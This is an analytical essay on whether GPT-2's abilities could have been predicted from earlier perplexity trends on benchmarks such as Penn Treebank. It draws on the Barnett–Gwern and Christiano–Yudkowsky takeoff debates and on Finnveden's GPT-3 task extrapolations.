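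The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by GPT-2, while most academic researchers in the field said it was nothing special. He agreed with the academics that it involved no real leap in methods, and guessed that another group could train a similar model for about $100,000. But he thought they had missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hard part of developing a technology. He considered GPT-2 "fundamentally qualitatively different" from earlier work, but cited no benchmark scores to support this. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* sided with the academics and proposed a less dramatic headline, "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator."

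The Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah summarises AI safety research, cited GPT-2's records on seven of eight benchmarks, but Shah was surprised because he had expected results this good to need more than a tenfold increase in data and model size. That kind of surprise could show up in a chart of scores against model size, but not in one of scores against dates.

The smallest GPT-2 model was 3.0 to 3.6 years behind the long trend on Penn Treebank, the oldest benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with how much its verse impressed one careful reader. Slate Star Codex's *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (2019) quotes verse that the writer Gwern Branwen had produced with GPT-2, some of it in perfect iambic pentameter, and judges the metre more competent than some students in advanced high-school English classes could manage. When the post came out in March, OpenAI had released only the smallest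 of the four models. Branwen had trained that model further on poetry, so it must have predicted verse much better than it predicted the *Wall Street Journal* text in Penn Treebank.

### Was GPT-2 predictable?

In 2021 this gap between scores and impressions became the subject of a dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had held a long conversation about whether AI would transform the world abruptly or gradually. Yudkowsky expected abrupt changes, while Christiano expected most trends to continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who thought AI would arrive as gradually as farming or industry had.

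In the discussion that followed the transcript, Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who had fitted lines to the Penn Treebank records, argued mainly about GPT-3 with Branwen, who publishes as Gwern. Several of their points apply equally to GPT-2.

Barnett's first premise was that results like GPT-3's were roughly predictable. GPT-3 came a year or two early on his chart, so a competent observer who extended the line in 2018 could have expected something similar soon. The same argument applies easily to GPT-2, since its lead over the long trend was about the same size.

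Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. He argued that two years' progress in perplexity would have interested nobody until they saw what else the model could do. He asked whether anyone in 2018 had predicted how GPT-2 would behave at 1.5 billion parameters. Barnett knew of nobody who had, but said this was a different and far more specific question than whether a model would reach a certain score.

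Barnett is right that these are different questions. But he also concedes that the chart wouldn't have led anyone in 2018 to expect a program that could write a passable essay about recycling. Still, people on both sides had made very few specific forecasts, so the lack of one for GPT-2 isn't a failed prediction by those who trust trends. Another participant thought the lack of forecasts showed that probably nobody had a reliable way to predict abilities, since such a method would have been worth a great deal of money and someone would have used it.

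It is also hard to find out afterwards what people had expected. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that researchers first called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, then within half a year said they had predicted it all along. He was a committed supporter of larger models, so he may be describing his opponents harshly. Even so, his account is a good reason to discount claims made after February 2019 that GPT-2 had been obvious.

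Gwern also objected to treating a continued trend as unremarkable. He argued that a long straight trend line is made up of many separate methods, each of which improves quickly and then levels off, and that the line stops if nobody finds the next method. Progress on Penn Treebank fits this well, since the long trend continued only because GPT-2 took over from specialised networks that had nearly stopped improving.

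Someone else in the discussion raised a good objection to this. If new methods arrived independently of old ones, a powerful one should often appear early and score far ahead of the trend. That seldom happens, so something must be keeping progress gradual. For language models, the likely cause is computing power, since transformers barely improved the Penn Treebank record until OpenAI could afford to train a large one.

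### Do abilities follow perplexity?

Barnett's second premise was that perplexity tracks performance on particular tasks. He accepted that a few abilities, such as arithmetic, might appear suddenly while perplexity fell smoothly, but he expected this to be much rarer than gradual improvement.

Gwern had already taken the opposite view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote that nothing in GPT-3's scores on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA would lead anyone to expect its humour and creative writing. But he also called the predictability of scaling "striking", and admitted he had expected the scaling curves to bend before models reached GPT-3's size. He thought the curves showed that models would keep improving, but not what they would be able to do next.

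Another participant compared this to transistors. Nobody could have used a graph of transistors per chip to predict when the smartphone would arrive, but people who took the graph seriously were right to expect a lot of cheap computing. Similarly, someone in 2018 could have predicted from the Penn Treebank trend that more capable models were coming, but not that they would write essays.

Barnett's main evidence, which Gwern's essay also mentions, was Meena, a chatbot that Google described in 2020. People rated whether its replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. Across several versions of the chatbot, the average of the two ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. This result shows that perplexity can track something ordinary users notice, but Google needed people's ratings to find the relationship, and nobody could have worked it out from the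 perplexities alone. The ratings also cover short replies in conversation, which is a narrower skill than writing an article.

Lukas Finnveden looked at a wider range of tasks in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He grouped the published results for the eight sizes of GPT-3 into eleven categories of task, including translation, reading comprehension and common sense. He rescaled each category so that guessing scored 0 and the best possible performance scored 1, then plotted the scores against each model's loss on held-out text. Most categories improved at similar rates, along roughly straight lines.

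Three categories didn't fit. On unscrambling words and on arithmetic, scores didn't improve across the smaller models, then rose very quickly. The third category was a set of questions that people had written to fool an earlier model, and only the largest GPT-3 had begun to improve on it. Finnveden suspected that unscrambling and arithmetic improved so abruptly because they are narrow skills, so a model that has learned one can apply it almost every time.

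Eight of the eleven categories therefore support Barnett. But they may exaggerate how regular progress is, because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor impossible for current models. Researchers would learn little from a task on which every model scored zero, and might never include it in such a collection. Finnveden also warned that when scores follow an S-shaped curve, it is hard to tell where the steep part will end without many results from beyond it. Although his trend lines were roughly straight, he thought the benchmarks understated how impressive GPT-3 was.

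### How steady progress can look sudden

Some tasks allow hardly any mistakes, which may explain why GPT-2's writing ability seemed to appear suddenly. The table shows a model's chance of writing passages of different lengths without error, if each word has a small chance of introducing an error that ruins the whole passage.

| Chance of a slip per word | 20-word sentence | 100-word paragraph | 300-word page |
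|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 94% | 74% | 41% |

Each model in the table makes about a third as many slips as the one before it, which is steady progress on a logarithmic scale. Someone who read only single sentences would see the writing improve from decent to good. But someone who read whole pages would probably report a breakthrough, because the first model produces almost nothing worth keeping, while the third produces a good page in two tries out of five.

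In real text, though, most poor word choices make a passage only slightly worse, and readers overlook many of them. That may be why the quality of generated text seems to improve more smoothly than the table implies. When OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter model in May 2019, it said the model was better than the smallest one, but that getting coherent text from the largest was easier still. This suggests gradual improvement within the GPT-2 family, although OpenAI gave no measurements.

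### Trend lines and milestones

Christiano wanted to look at more than perplexity, and pointed out that researchers usually also extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about. In his view, the graphs of perplexity and of individual tasks together showed that trends had continued where pessimists had expected them to break. He was willing to make forecasts about benchmarks, revenue or jobs, and asked critics who thought these were the wrong measures to propose better ones.

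Yudkowsky answered that the events that matter are milestones, which are often hard to define even after they have happened. One of his examples was GPT-2, which had been shocking. GPT-3 had taken the shock further, but he didn't know how to discuss that with somebody who thinks of progress as a smooth fall in perplexity. He said that nobody could use a smooth graph of human brain size over the last million years to predict when people would land on the moon. He admitted that choosing the right milestone in advance was much harder than recognising it later.

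Christiano's request was reasonable, because a theory that predicts jumps only in things nobody measures can't be shown to be wrong. But Yudkowsky could be right that the Penn Treebank graph leaves out what mattered about GPT-2, even if he had no better graph.

Such a graph would probably need a mark at the perplexity where a page of generated text starts to seem coherent. A similar mark works for programs that play Go. Their ratings can rise fairly smoothly while their wins against top professionals go from none to nearly all, but a forecaster can see the change coming by marking the professionals' ratings on the graph. Nobody had made an equivalent mark for language models before GPT-2, because nobody knew what the right perplexity was. Human performance would have been the wrong place for it, because GPT-2 impressed readers while still far from the human level on LAMBADA.

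### The same perplexity with different abilities

No single score on the Penn Treebank graph would have shown whether a model, old or new, could write ordinary English. The 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 scored slightly worse than the old record holder, but it could continue ordinary English text on a huge range of subjects. The record holder couldn't have written a normal paragraph, because it had learned only from the benchmark's processed financial news.

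Transformer-XL's perplexity on WikiText-103 was within a point of GPT-2's, but it was trained only on Wikipedia articles, which don't prepare a model well to write a short story or answer a reader's question.

The results for Meena and GPT-3 don't have this problem, because each came from one team that trained models of different sizes on the same kind of text. They are good evidence that lower perplexity brings more ability within such a family of models. The trend before GPT-2, however, is made up of specialist models, each adapted to one benchmark. Half a year of progress on that trend might not improve general writing at all, and switching to a model trained on the web could improve it a great deal without changing the score.

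OpenAI's table of results did contain some evidence of GPT-2's breadth. A single model held seven records that several separately trained systems had previously shared. Calculating years of progress one benchmark at a time leaves this out. Yet Radford and colleagues were aiming for breadth, and they described the systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists".

Scores on the other tasks don't capture the surprise either. GPT-2 was far below the best specialised systems in translation, summarization and question answering, so the standard calculation would put it behind the trend on all three. It set a record on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 got 70.7% right, compared with 63.7% for the previous best program and over 92% for people. But Amodei and Vincent were struck by how many tasks a program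 trained only to predict the next word could attempt.

Earlier results on Penn Treebank, the WikiText sets and LAMBADA can be used to measure how far ahead of trend GPT-2 was at predicting those texts. This is a useful check on the claim that its scores broke from earlier progress. The same measurement isn't possible for GPT-2 as a writer or as a general-purpose program, because there was no series of earlier results for either.

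### Measures that begin with GPT-2

Later measures are closer to what people cared about, but they include no models from before GPT-2. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by the time a skilled person would need. Its series begins with GPT-2, so it can show whether later models were ahead of trend but not whether GPT-2 was. Finnveden's plots have the same limitation, since all eight of his models came out with GPT-3 in 2020. The fourth smallest is about the size of GPT-2, but its results don't show how fast models improved before 2019.

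Running the new tests on old models wouldn't help much. The specialised networks of 2016 to 2018 would fail almost every task that METR uses, so we couldn't calculate a rate of progress from their scores. GPT-2 would then look infinitely far ahead only because the tests were too hard for earlier models.

Ratings of writing quality would work better, because readers can rank bad text as well as good. OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each of the four GPT-2 models at each setting it used, and researchers have shared the code for at least some of the older record holders. Someone could train the older designs on the same general web text, mix their output with GPT-2's and ask readers to rate each passage without telling them which model wrote it. Dating each design by its first publication would give an approximate trend in writing quality before February 2019. That trend would miss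 any gains from better training text, and retraining old designs on far more text than they originally had could make the earlier models look better than they were.
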